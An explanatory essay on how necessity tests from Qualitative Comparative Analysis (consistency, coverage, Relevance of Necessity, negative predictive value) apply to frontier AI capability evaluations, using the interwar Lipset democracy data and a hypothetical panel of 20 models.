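# Trivially necessary conditions in AI capability evaluation: when nearly every model has the capability

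## How a necessity test works and why a universal capability always passes

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome does not occur without it. Social scientists often make claims about such conditions. A historian may hold, for instance, that no social revolution happens unless the state has first broken down. AI safety testing now relies heavily on claims of the same form. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, cannot wait to see whether a model helps somebody build a biological weapon, so they test for the capabilities that such a harm would require.

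Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes one form of necessity test, the bottleneck assessment. Suppose experts believe that novices cannot make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill. The developer then tests whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols. If it cannot, the bottleneck remains, and the developer has grounds to call the risk low. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on similar reasoning. Google defines its "critical capability levels", the thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm. It treats a model that reaches none of these thresholds as acceptable to deploy, because such a model should lack what the harm requires.

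Both procedures work only if somebody knows which capabilities the harm requires. The Frontier Model Forum leaves that to domain experts, but test results could help too. An evaluator could have several models attempt a harmful task in a safe simulation, then list the capabilities shared by all the models that succeeded. However, a capability that every tested model has will be on the list even if it has nothing to do with the harm. Social scientists, who have compared countries and organisations in much this way since the 1980s, ran into the same problem.

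### Necessity, sufficiency and correlation

*Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of Adrian Duşa's textbook on comparative methods, collects three definitions from the work of the political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz. With X for the condition and Y for the outcome, they are:

- X is necessary for Y if X is always present when Y occurs.
- X is necessary for Y if Y does not occur in the absence of X.
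- X is necessary for Y if the cases of Y are a subset of the cases of X.

The three wordings are logically equivalent, since each rules out only cases that have Y but lack X. But they suggest different ways to look for evidence. Someone using the first wording collects the successes and looks at what they share. Someone using the second looks for cases without X and checks whether any succeeded. If X is a capability that every model has, the first search finds X in every success, while the second finds no cases to check.

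Conversely, X is sufficient for Y if every case of X is also a case of Y. *Set Relations in Social Research* (Ragin, 2006) uses the example that democracies do not go to war with each other. If this claim is true, shared democracy is sufficient for peace between two countries. It is not necessary, because many other pairs of countries are also at peace.

Neither relation is a correlation. *Analysis of necessity* illustrates the difference with two hypotheses from Goertz. The first is that the higher a country's level of economic development, the more likely it is to be a democracy. The second is that a minimum level of development is necessary for democracy. A rich dictatorship counts against the first hypothesis but not the second, which doesn't imply that rich countries will be democracies. Only a very poor democracy would count against the second. A necessity claim also doesn't automatically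 hold when both of its terms are negated. Even if development is necessary for democracy, a lack of development is not necessary for a lack of democracy, since there are rich dictatorships.

### The table and the score

When condition and outcome are both a matter of yes or no, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Condition absent | Condition present |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome present** | a | c |
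| **Outcome absent** | b | d |

A strict claim of necessity requires an empty cell a. Sufficiency requires an empty cell d, and a perfect positive correlation requires both to be empty. Real data are seldom that clean, so researchers use a graded score, necessity consistency, which is the share of outcome cases that have the condition:

necessity consistency = c / (a + c)

A score of 1 means that no counterexample turned up. The formula uses only the top row of the table and leaves out cells b and d, which hold all the cases where the outcome did not happen.

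The score is part of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s. A QCA researcher describes each case by the sets it belongs to, such as developed countries or countries whose democracy survived, and then looks for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for the outcome, alone or in combination. Membership is all or nothing in a "crisp" set and a matter of degree in a "fuzzy" set, where each case gets a score from 0 (fully out) to 1 (fully in), and 0.5 means it is as much in as out. In Ragin's example, a disgruntled observer of the 2000 American presidential election gives the United States 0.75 in the set of democracies. The researcher has to justify these scores from knowledge of the subject, not just from where a case falls between the lowest and highest values in the data.

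With fuzzy sets, a case fits a necessity claim if its score in the condition (X) is at least as high as its score in the outcome (Y). Consistency is the sum of the smaller of the two scores for each case, divided by the sum of the outcome scores, or Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y. A model with 0.3 in a capability and 0.8 in success adds 0.3 to the numerator and 0.8 to the denominator, which lowers consistency. With crisp data, the formula again gives c/(a + c). Schneider (2018), in *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, sets the minimum consistency for a necessary condition at 0.9.

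### Twenty models and three capabilities

In a hypothetical panel of 20 models, an evaluator gives each model the same harmful task in a test environment, and five succeed. The evaluator also knows which models have each of three capabilities. All 20 have capability A, 19 have B, and eight have C. The five successful models have all three.

| Capability | a | b | c | d | Consistency for success | Consistency for failure |
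|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5/5 = 1 | 15/15 = 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 5/5 = 1 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 5/5 = 1 | 3/15 = 0.20 |

The three capabilities look the same in the success column. The last column shows the results of the same test with the outcome reversed, which checks whether each capability is necessary for *failing* at the task. A passes with a perfect score and B passes at the usual threshold. Only C fails, as one would hope for a capability related to success.

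Any condition that is present in every case gets the same result as A. Cells a and b count the cases that lack the condition, so both are empty, and c/(a + c) reduces to c/c, which is 1 provided the outcome happened at least once. This holds for any outcome, whether success or failure. The same is true of fuzzy sets. If every case scores 1 in the condition, the smaller of X and Y is always Y, so the numerator and denominator are the same sum.

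A nearly universal condition has most of the same advantage. If m cases lack the condition, at most m of the n cases with the outcome can lack it, so consistency cannot fall below 1 − m/n. One model lacks B and 15 models fail, so B's score for failure could not have been below 0.93. Only five models succeed, so B's score for success could have been as low as 0.8 if the model without B had been among them. B's perfect score for success therefore depends on that single model's failure. This is weak evidence, because an unrelated capability that common would usually pass by chance.

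The same thing happens with real data. Schneider's article is a reply to Thiem, who had accepted as necessary any condition that passed the consistency threshold. One of Thiem's examples used a dataset on whether democracies survived between the two world wars. The condition "economically developed or not urbanised" scored 0.96 for the survival of democracy. Schneider ran the test for the breakdown of democracy and got 0.95. Nearly every country in the data met the condition, since either being developed or not being urbanised was enough. Schneider argues that anyone who accepts the first result must also accept the second, which would make the same condition necessary for both the survival and the breakdown of democracy.

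### Triviality and low relevance

A condition can pass the test and still be uninformative in two ways. It is trivial when almost every case has it, so cell b is near zero (cell a is already near zero because the condition passed). It has low relevance when many cases have the condition without the outcome, so d is large compared with c. Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, treats triviality and relevance as separate questions, and *Analysis of necessity* follows him in tying triviality to cell b and relevance to cell d.

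Ragin does not keep the two faults apart. He calls a necessary condition trivial if it is strongly present in most cases, whether or not they show the outcome. For example, a social movement may well need people with grievances, but there are nearly always such people, so a lack of them hardly ever holds a movement back. Freedom from government repression is not trivial in this sense, because governments often do repress movements. This definition concerns cell b, but the measure Ragin then proposes is coverage, the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome, which depends only on cells c and d. He illustrates it with the fact that almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk. He considers milk irrelevant because former milk drinkers vastly outnumber addicts. They do, but hardly anyone has never drunk milk, so the example has both faults and cannot show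 which of them coverage detects.

The two faults are easy to confuse because they rise and fall together within a single panel. Fifteen of the 20 models failed, so b and d must add up to 15, and every model that moves out of b lands in d. The faults stop moving together only when the outcome becomes much more common or much rarer.

Suppose that 19 out of 20 models succeed and all 20 have some capability. Then d is 1 and coverage is a high 0.95, but the capability is as trivial as A because no model lacks it. Now suppose that an evaluator tests 200 models, 100 of them have the capability, and five of those 100 succeed while every other model fails. Coverage is only 0.05, but the condition is far from trivial, because 100 models lacked the capability and all 100 failed. Having the capability would be a poor warning sign, since 95 of every 100 warnings would be false, but lacking it would be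 a rather good reason to worry less about a model. Schneider therefore uses separate measures for the two faults. Coverage is used to detect a condition with far more cases than the outcome has, like the capability that 100 of the 200 models share. An index called Relevance of Necessity is used to detect a condition that is close to constant, like the capability that all 20 models have.

An ordinary correlation could not replace either. On the panel of 20, C correlates with success at 0.71 and B at 0.13, while A's correlation is undefined because A does not vary. That order looks right, but every case in cell d lowers the correlation, and a necessary condition is allowed to have such cases. For example, a capability that five of the failing models lacked and ten had would correlate with success at only 0.33, even though no model without it ever succeeded.

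### Which capability to watch

The evaluator of the 20 models now has a list of A, B and C, each with a perfect score, but the list doesn't help in deciding what to do. If the evaluator monitors new models for A, every model will be flagged, including all the ones that failed. Restricting A would mean restricting the whole panel, and no observation suggests that removing A from a model would make it fail. The Frontier Model Forum applies a similar standard to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. A useful benchmark must still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, whatever the absolute scores.

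If one of the three capabilities is gating, meaning its absence stops some models, it is probably C. All twelve models that lacked C failed. This doesn't prove that C is gating, since the eight models with C may also be the largest or most recent, and some other trait they share may explain why five of them succeeded. The other three failed, so the task must require something besides C.

The 20 results don't show that A is unnecessary either. If A is the ability to follow written instructions, for example, a model without it would quite likely fail the task. But we would believe that because we know what the task involves, and the 20 results add no evidence for it.

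This matters for proposals to monitor necessary conditions. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers track "precursory capabilities", smaller components that a model needs before it can have a dangerous capability. The paper describes them as "but for" skills, without which the action is impossible. It arranges them on a spectrum from basic core capabilities to ones close to catastrophic risk, which can serve as warning lines. The basic end of such a spectrum probably includes skills that all current models already have, which makes those skills useless as warning lines even if they are necessary.

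The opposite danger is that the supposed precursor is not required at all. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists the necessity of precursor capabilities among the assumptions that evaluators should state and defend. If the assumption is false, a developer who waits for the precursor to appear may build a dangerous model without noticing. The paper accepts that some orderings are plausible (a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door) but argues that nobody can yet justify such an assumption rigorously. A perfect score for a universal capability does not provide that justification. Suppose a developer trains a narrow model for biological design that lacks A, and argues that it must be safe because every successful model so far had A. The panel cannot support this argument because it includes no models without A.

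## Literacy and democratic survival: measures of triviality

The interwar dataset in which "economically developed or not urbanised" passed the necessity test covers 18 European countries. QCA researchers often try out their methods on it and call it the Lipset data, after the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. It records whether each country was economically developed, urbanised, literate, industrialised and politically stable, and whether its democracy survived. One version uses yes-or-no scores and another uses graded, or fuzzy, scores.

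In the yes-or-no version, democracy survived in eight countries. All eight were literate and all eight were developed, so both conditions have a necessity consistency of 1. They differ in the ten countries where democracy broke down. Five of those were literate too, but only two were developed. *Analysis of necessity* reports these scores:

| Condition | a | b | c | d | Consistency | Coverage | RoN |
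|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| Development | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Coverage and Relevance of Necessity (RoN) both rank development above literacy, but they use different cells of the table and go wrong in different circumstances.

### Coverage

In terms of the table's cells, necessity coverage is

coverage = c / (c + d), or Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X for graded data

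Thirteen countries were literate and eight of them kept their democracies, so literacy's coverage is 8/13. Ragin argues that a condition with very low coverage hardly constrains the outcome. He gives associating with addicts as an example of a relevant condition for heroin addiction. If many of the people who associate with addicts become addicted, and hardly anyone else does, coverage is high and the condition is worth attention.

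Ragin insists that researchers check consistency before they calculate coverage, because the same fraction also measures something else. The share of developed countries that kept their democracies is both the coverage of development as a *necessary* condition and its consistency as a *sufficient* one. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show by itself that development was necessary for democratic survival.

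Coverage is a weak measure of triviality because it leaves out cell b. If all 18 countries had been literate, b would be empty and literacy would be completely trivial, but its coverage would still be 8/18, or 0.44. The coverage of a universal condition always equals the share of cases with the outcome. This is also the lowest possible score for a condition without counterexamples, so 0.615 is closer to the bottom of the scale than it looks.

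### Goertz's measure and Relevance of Necessity

Goertz's measure, from *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, looks for the other fault. In graded data, a condition is trivial if almost every case scores close to 1 in it, so Goertz measures how far the scores fall short of 1. *Analysis of necessity* prints the formula as

T = (1/N) × Σ [(1 − X) / (1 − Y)]

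where N is the number of cases. A result near 0 means that the condition is trivial, and a higher one that it is more relevant. If every case scores 1 in the condition, every numerator is 0 and so is T.

The trouble comes from dividing case by case. Take a country with 0.90 in the condition and 0.99 in democratic survival. It is a near miss for the necessity claim, and it lowers the numerator of consistency by only 0.09. In Goertz's measure, its ratio is 0.10/0.01, or 10. In a dataset of 18 countries, this one country adds 0.56 to the average, and a few more like it would push T above 1, where it is hard to interpret. Ragin objects to Goertz's ratios in general, because small scores easily produce large ratios and a weak example of the phenomenon counts as much as a strong one. Ragin's own measures add up the scores first and divide afterwards. (Goertz nevertheless thanks Ragin for the comment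 that led to his basic measure of triviality.)

The printed formula is also undefined for any case with a full score in the outcome, since 1 − Y is then 0. It therefore can't be used as it stands on yes-or-no data, where every case with the outcome has a full score. Each of the eight surviving democracies in the Lipset data would contribute 0/0. Leaving those eight out and averaging over the other ten countries would give 0.5 for literacy and 0.8 for development.

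These are the RoN scores in the table above, and the match is no accident. RoN comes from the same textbook as Schneider and Wagemann's chapter *Potential pitfalls in the analysis of necessity and sufficiency* (2012), and it keeps Goertz's idea but changes the arithmetic:

RoN = Σ (1 − X) / Σ (1 − min(X, Y))

RoN sums across cases before dividing, so a single near miss can't dominate. Because min(X, Y) is never larger than X, the denominator is never smaller than the numerator, and RoN can't exceed 1. It is undefined only if every case scores 1 on both the condition and the outcome.

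With yes-or-no data the formula becomes a matter of counting. A case adds 1 to the numerator if it lacks the condition and 0 if it has it, so the numerator is a + b. In the denominator, min(X, Y) equals 1 only for cases that have both condition and outcome, which are the cases in cell c. Every other case adds 1. The result is

RoN = (a + b) / (a + b + d)

If there are no counterexamples, a is 0 and RoN is b/(b + d), the share of cases without the outcome that also lack the condition. Five of the ten failed democracies were illiterate, and eight of the ten were undeveloped.

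This form also shows that, with yes-or-no data and no counterexamples, RoN equals 1 minus the consistency of the test with the outcome reversed, which is d/(b + d). The equality may not hold when the data are graded.

### Coverage and RoN on the panel of 20 models

Capabilities A, B and C all had a perfect consistency for success on the hypothetical panel. The two indices separate them:

| Capability | Coverage | RoN |
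|---|---|---|
| A | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0/15 = 0 |
| B | 5/19 = 0.26 | 1/15 = 0.07 |
| C | 5/8 = 0.63 | 12/15 = 0.80 |

A is completely trivial by RoN, and B is nearly so. Coverage ranks the capabilities in the same order, but A's coverage of 0.25 does not by itself show whether every model has A or A is merely much more common than success.

Coverage and RoN can also differ sharply. On the panel where 19 of 20 models succeeded, the universal capability has a coverage of 0.95 but an RoN of 0. The capability that 100 of 200 models shared has a coverage of 0.05 but an RoN of 100/195, or 0.51.

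Coverage and RoN measure how much room the data left for the necessity claim to fail. Neither adds evidence that C has anything to do with success. When there are no counterexamples, an evaluator can calculate both from the number of models on the panel, the number that have the capability and the number that succeed. Any other capability that eight models had, including all five successful ones, would therefore get the same scores as C.

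### Where RoN fails

Counterexamples to necessity raise RoN, making the condition look more relevant, because cell a appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If four of the eight surviving democracies had been illiterate, the consistency of literacy would drop from 1 to 0.5, but its RoN would rise from 0.5 to 9/14, or 0.64.

*Analysis of necessity* gives a real example from a third version of the Lipset data, in which development has a low, a middle and a high level. Three of the surviving democracies were at the middle level and five at the high level. If we test the middle level alone as a necessary condition, its consistency is a poor 0.375, but its RoN is 0.867, higher than the 0.800 for development as a whole. Duşa dismisses this RoN score because the condition isn't necessary. RoN, like coverage, is informative only for a condition that has already passed the consistency test.

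A passed test doesn't remove every problem. Suppose that 19 models on a panel of 20 have a capability and succeed, while the remaining model lacks it and fails. Consistency, coverage and RoN are all 1. The capability is nearly universal, and the perfect RoN comes from one failing model. RoN is a proportion, so it doesn't distinguish one out of one from 100 out of 100. Buche (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, offers a separate formula for detecting skewed membership, but on a small panel it is enough to count the models that lack the capability. (How many there must be to rule out chance is a question for a test of independence.)

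With graded scores, a condition can be constant without being close to 1, and RoN doesn't detect this. For example, if every model on a panel scores 0.5 in some capability and 0.4 in success, consistency is 1 because the capability scores are never lower than the success scores. RoN is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and coverage is 0.8. All three values are high, although the capability doesn't vary. The lack of the capability also scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every model and gets the same results, so the evaluator would conclude that success requires both the capability and its absence.

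Duşa gives a less extreme example with five made-up cases, whose scores in the condition run from 0.30 to 0.70. The condition has a consistency of 1 and its negation has 0.814. He regards this as a feature of fuzzy sets, which allow a case to belong partly to a set and partly to its opposite. Evaluators therefore have reason to look at the spread of the scores before calculating any index, especially if most models cluster around the middle of a scale.

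### Conditions that grow until they pass

In the graded Lipset data, the necessity test produces a stranger set of results. These are some of the scores from *Analysis of necessity*:

| Condition | Consistency | Coverage | RoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.811 |
| Literate | 0.991 | 0.643 | 0.509 |
| Stable | 0.920 | 0.707 | 0.680 |
| Literate and stable | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
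| Developed, urban or industrial | 0.903 | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| Developed, or not urban | 0.964 | 0.506 | 0.183 |
| Not urban, or industrial | 0.989 | 0.511 | 0.157 |

Development had a perfect score in the yes-or-no version but now fails the usual threshold of 0.9. The yes-or-no data show only that the surviving democracies counted as developed, while the graded data also show that some of them scored lower in development than in survival. Development had looked like the better of the two conditions, but with the finer coding it no longer counts as necessary, and literacy still does.

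The last two rows are more surprising. The condition that a country is either industrialised or not urbanised has a consistency of 0.989, though it is hard to think of a reason why a democracy would need it. QCA scores an "either-or" condition by taking the highest score among its parts. Adding another alternative can therefore raise a country's score but never lower it, so consistency can only stay the same or rise, and a condition will eventually pass if enough alternatives are added.

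Development on its own has a consistency of 0.831 and fails. Adding "or not urbanised" raises consistency to 0.964, so the condition passes, but RoN falls from 0.811 to 0.183 and coverage from 0.775 to 0.506. That coverage is only slightly above what a condition shared fully by all 18 countries would have, which is about 0.47, the average democratic survival score implied by the published data. Schneider considers RoN particularly important for either-or conditions because they tend to be very large sets.

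Some either-or conditions do better. "Developed, urban or industrial" passes with a RoN of 0.704, presumably because the three traits tend to occur in the same countries, so each added alternative brings in few new countries.

Joining conditions with "and" has the opposite effect, since QCA then takes the lower score and the set shrinks. Stability alone has a RoN of 0.680, and requiring literacy as well raises this to 0.800 while lowering consistency by only 0.005. So a condition that looks rather trivial on its own can still make a combination less trivial, which an evaluator who dropped literacy because of its own RoN would miss.

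Computers make the problem with either-or conditions worse, because they can search for passing conditions automatically. Each of the five Lipset conditions can appear in an either-or condition as it is, appear negated, or be left out. That makes 242 possible conditions, ten of which consist of a single trait or its negation. With 20 capabilities instead of five traits, there would be nearly 3.5 billion. Duşa compares uncritical use of such a search to fishing for data, and says researchers should test theoretical expectations instead.

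An evaluator can create an either-or condition without running a search, by defining a capability broadly. Suppose that seven models on the panel of 20 can write working code to exploit a software flaw, and that four of the five successful models are among them. The consistency of this skill is 0.8, so it fails as a necessary condition. The evaluator then measures "cyber capability" instead, which a model has if it can either write such code or explain a published flaw. Eighteen models now qualify, including all five that succeeded. Consistency rises to 1, but RoN falls from 0.81 to 0.13. The evaluator has widened the definition until almost every model meets it, without finding the capability that the harm requires.

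### Thiem and Schneider

Some methodologists deny that such conditions are a problem. The argument began over a later step in QCA, when a researcher has tested for necessary conditions and is looking for combinations of conditions that are sufficient for the outcome. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible combinations, and most datasets have cases for only some of them. Schneider and Wagemann give the example of a study of when public shaming makes a country observe international fishing rules. The study covered ten countries, which fell into eight of the combinations and left 24 with no cases.

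Researchers can simplify their results by making assumptions about combinations of conditions with no observed cases, but some assumptions contradict a necessity claim. Someone who holds that literacy is necessary for democratic survival can't also assume that an illiterate country of some unobserved type would have remained democratic. Schneider and Wagemann developed a procedure, enhanced standard analysis, that prohibits such contradictions. Under it, each condition that researchers accept as necessary limits the assumptions they can make later.

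Thiem (2015), in *Standards of Good Practice and the Methodology of Necessary Conditions*, argues that the procedure is self-defeating. He searched the Lipset data for all necessary conditions, including either-or conditions, and listed eight. Together, these ruled out every assumption about the empty combinations, leaving only the "conservative" solution, which QCA produces when the researcher makes no assumptions. Thiem also reanalysed 21 published studies at a consistency threshold of 0.75. For 29 of the 32 outcomes he could assess, the procedure blocked every assumption that would have simplified the result.

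Thiem accepted all those conditions because he regards necessity as a purely logical relation. In his view, coverage scores "are no criterion for the necessity of a condition", and the parts of an either-or condition don't need a common concept to connect them. If P is necessary for an outcome, then "P or anything else" is necessary too. A necessary condition doesn't have to be a cause either. Thiem's examples include wet streets, which are logically necessary for rain because it doesn't rain without the streets getting wet.

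Schneider replies that a meaningful necessity claim must have high consistency, be empirically relevant and make conceptual sense. He starts from ten conditions in the Lipset data, which are Thiem's eight plus literacy and stability separately. He rejects the six with a RoN below 0.5. (The headings for coverage and RoN in his table appear to be swapped, but his discussion fits the scores given here.) The remaining four are literacy, stability, the two combined, and "developed, urban or industrial". Schneider suggests that this last condition could stand for a broader concept, a modernised society, with development, urbanisation and industry as its attributes. None of the four reduces the analysis to the conservative solution.

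Thiem is right about the logic. "Not urban, or industrial" meets the definition of a necessary condition about as well as literacy does, and a low RoN doesn't change that. But a relation that still holds no matter which alternative is added to the condition is of little use to someone who wants to know what prevents an outcome.

Thiem's result fails even without the relevance requirement, because it depends on accepting all ten conditions together. Schneider notes that accepting any one of them does not lead to the conservative solution, even if a researcher ignores relevance and conceptual meaning. Combining the conditions would be legitimate if each had perfect consistency, because an outcome that never occurs without P and never occurs without Q occurs only when both are present. With imperfect scores, the exceptions add up, so four conditions that each miss a quarter of the outcome cases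 could leave no case that satisfies all four. Something like this happened in one of the datasets that Thiem reanalysed with the 0.75 threshold. Schneider shows that the eight either-or conditions there contradict each other when combined, so no case could satisfy them all.

An evaluator who lists required capabilities faces the same risk. If each has a consistency of 0.9, a model that lacks one of them may still be unsafe, and the whole list can be much less reliable than any item on it.

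Requiring a condition to make conceptual sense would help against "not urban, or industrial", but it helps less when the conditions are capabilities. "Cyber capability" is a meaningful concept, and so is following written instructions, which all current models can do. A broad capability usually has a sensible name, which can make it harder to notice that almost every model has the capability.

### Whether to test for necessity separately

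Thiem has a more basic objection, which he mentions only in a footnote. He doubts that separate tests for necessary conditions are useful, because a necessary condition need not make a difference to the outcome. Schneider calls people who hold this view "idealists" and calls himself and most other QCA researchers "realists". Idealists look for the simplest set of sufficient combinations that together account for the outcome. If the data are good enough, "one or another of these combinations" is itself a necessary condition with no redundant parts, so a separate test adds nothing.

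Schneider argues that the data are seldom good enough. For the Lipset data, the simplest solution is that democracy survived in countries that were developed but not industrialised, or urbanised and stable. Its consistency as a necessary condition is only 0.714. He ran 84 analyses on Thiem's 21 datasets, covering each outcome and its opposite at two thresholds. Only 17 gave a single solution that passed the tests for both necessity and sufficiency.

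Dropping the separate test also wouldn't settle how to treat a universal capability. On the panel of 20, the simplest solution would probably omit capability A. But QCA can omit A only by assuming that a model with the other ingredients of success would still succeed without it. If the evaluator declares A necessary, enhanced standard analysis rules out that assumption and A stays in the solution. No model on the panel lacked A, so the data support neither choice. An advantage of the idealist approach is that the evaluator must ask whether a capability makes a difference, which checking consistency alone does not require.

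### Where to set the cut-off

Anyone who uses RoN to reject conditions has to decide what counts as low. Schneider treats scores below 0.5 as low, so literacy passes with 0.509. *Analysis of necessity* uses a cut-off of 0.6, so literacy fails. Duşa calls 0.6 a decent threshold but doesn't say why, and Schneider gives no reason for 0.5 either. In the yes-or-no data, literacy scores exactly 0.5 because five of the ten failed democracies were illiterate. If a sixth had been illiterate, the score would have been 0.6. So whether literacy counts as a relevant condition for democracy can depend on a single country and an unexplained cut-off.

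A similar complaint applies to the cut-off for consistency. Thiem asks why necessity should require 0.9 when 0.75 is acceptable for sufficiency, since every claim of one kind can be rewritten as a claim of the other. For example, "literacy is necessary for survival" means the same as "survival is sufficient for literacy". Schneider answers that 0.9 is the minimum in the standard works and that Thiem gives no argument against it. It is fair to expect Thiem to make the case for a change, but this doesn't explain why the cut-off should be 0.9.

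Only a RoN score of zero can be interpreted without a convention. It means that every case had the condition, so the data could not have counted against it. Any cut-off above zero would have to come from the purpose of the test. If a capability has no counterexamples, its RoN in yes-or-no data is the share of failing models that lack it. An evaluator could clear these models by checking for this capability alone, provided that the pattern holds for new models. Checking for C would clear 12 of the 15 failing models on the panel, and checking for B would clear one. Coverage is the share of the models not cleared that are capable of the harm, which is five of eight for C and five of 19 for B.

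An evaluator who knows how much further testing costs, and how much harm would result from clearing a dangerous model by mistake, could calculate how many models a check must clear to be worth running. That would justify a cut-off for one laboratory and one harm, but not a general standard. A capability that met the cut-off could still have accompanied success only by coincidence.

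## Motivated employees: how much evidence a passed test gives

A low RoN means that a condition would be of little use even if it were necessary, but it doesn't settle whether the condition is necessary. De Souter (2024) points out in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* that Goertz's measure, on which RoN builds, takes necessity for granted. Goertz calculates the measure only over the cases that fit the necessity claim. The formula printed in *Analysis of necessity* omits this restriction, which excludes near misses and keeps the measure from exceeding 1. Leaving out the counterexamples makes sense for someone who already accepts the claim and wants to know how much it matters. But an evaluator who has just found that every successful model had some capability first needs to know how strongly the results support the claim.

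### Two companies

De Souter, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, invents two companies, Λ and Φ, to show how much the support a passed test gives can vary. The hypothesis is that employees are motivated by their work when their competence matches its challenge, meaning that both are present or both are absent. The question is whether such a match is necessary for motivation.

| Company | a: motivated, no match | b: unmotivated, no match | c: motivated, match | d: unmotivated, match | Necessity consistency | Negative predictive value |
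|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Φ | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last column is the share of employees without a match who are also unmotivated:

negative predictive value = b / (a + b)

De Souter swaps two names that QCA researchers use when they test for necessity, because she starts from the test for sufficiency. Her "coverage" is c/(a + c), which they call consistency, and her "consistency" is c/(c + d), which they call coverage. She also uses "contrapositive coverage" for negative predictive value, a term from the evaluation of yes-or-no predictions.

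Consistency is 0.91 in both companies, just above the usual threshold of 0.9. But in Λ, 200 of the 211 employees (95 percent) have a match. About the same share of motivated employees would have one even if a match had nothing to do with motivation, so 0.91 is unimpressive. De Souter concludes that Λ provides little evidence of necessity. Employees without a match are actually more likely to be motivated, since ten of the 11 are, compared with only half of those with a match.

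In Φ, 65 percent of employees have a match, so a consistency of 0.91 is much higher than we would expect if matches were unrelated to motivation. Only ten of the 110 employees without a match are motivated.

Negative predictive value matters directly to safety evaluators. A developer who relies on a bottleneck assessment infers that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, and negative predictive value is the share of past cases in which that inference would have been right. If the employees of Λ were models and motivation were success at a harmful task, the inference would have been wrong for ten models out of 11, even though the capability had passed the necessity test.

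### Whether cases with neither feature count

The two companies differ only in cell b, which holds the employees with neither a match nor motivation. De Souter's argument for counting them rests on contraposition, the rule that "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q, then not P". If a match is necessary for motivation, then every motivated employee has a match. By contraposition, every employee without a match is unmotivated. Only an employee in cell a can violate either statement, so both scores penalise the same cases, in proportion to different totals:

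necessity consistency = 1 − a / (a + c)

negative predictive value = 1 − a / (a + b)

De Souter then appeals to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who argued in 1945 that evidence for a statement is also evidence for any logically equivalent statement. Otherwise, the strength of the evidence would depend on the claim's wording. This principle, the equivalence criterion, has the well-known and odd consequence that a white shoe is evidence for "all ravens are black", because that statement is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven".

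Ragin took the opposite view in 2006. He wrote that a case with both features is "clearly more relevant" to a claim of this kind than a case with low scores in both. He appealed to common sense, and De Souter objects that he gave no other justification. Ragin's wording allows cases with neither feature some relevance, but his consistency formula gives them none when the data are yes-or-no.

His later advice is more accommodating. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, calls high consistency only a first step and wants supporting theory and evidence, preferably from individual cases, before a researcher calls a condition necessary. He also recommends plotting both the condition and its absence against both the outcome and its absence, and checking each plot for necessity and sufficiency. Anyone who does this will calculate the consistency of "no condition" as sufficient for "no outcome", which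 is negative predictive value, though Ragin doesn't single it out.

Political scientists argued about these cases two decades before De Souter. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, criticised research designs that use only some combinations of condition and outcome, such as those that sample only cases with the outcome. He proposed an "All Cases Design" and argued that every case in a carefully defined population contributes to the inference. In his account, earlier authors denied this because they assumed that the outcome, or the condition, would be equally common whether or not the necessity claim was true. If the outcome is equally common either way, so are cases without it, and finding one doesn't favour the claim. Seawright considered the assumption unjustified in general. He reanalysed two well-known studies and found that sampling from all cases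 gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only cases with the outcome.

Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in *Watching Your Posterior*, acknowledged that Seawright's technique was a fundamental critique of their own procedure and of Ragin's. They and another political scientist, Kevin Clarke, argued against it on technical grounds. De Souter holds that none of these arguments shows that cases with neither feature are irrelevant.

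Some of the disagreement disappears if we ask how each case was chosen. If an evaluator picks a model because it lacks a capability and then gives it the harmful task, the model could succeed and be a counterexample, so its failure is evidence that the capability is necessary. If the evaluator instead picks a model after seeing it fail and then checks whether it has the capability, neither result could be a counterexample, just as checking the colour of a shoe could not reveal a white raven. Both models may end up in cell b, but only the first tested the necessity claim. If the evaluator chooses the whole panel before seeing any results, every model without the capability tests the claim.

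### De Souter's simulation

De Souter also tested her measures on artificial data, where she knew the true causes. She used Coincidence Analysis (CNA), a newer relative of QCA that looks for combinations of conditions that are together sufficient and necessary for an outcome. Her program generated 50,000 random causal structures, each with two to four alternative routes to the outcome and two to four conditions per route. For each structure, it listed every case the structure allows, deleted 20 to 50 percent of them, and drew 100 observations from the rest. It replaced 5 to 30 percent of the observations with cases that contradict the structure, then duplicated cases to vary prevalence, the share of cases with the outcome, from 0.6 to 0.9.

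CNA searched this data for causal models at 16 combinations of the two standard thresholds. De Souter separated the models that also reached the same thresholds on her two new measures from those that didn't. The new measures were specificity, b/(b + d), which she uses to assess sufficiency, and negative predictive value. A model counted as correct if it made no false claim about what causes the outcome.

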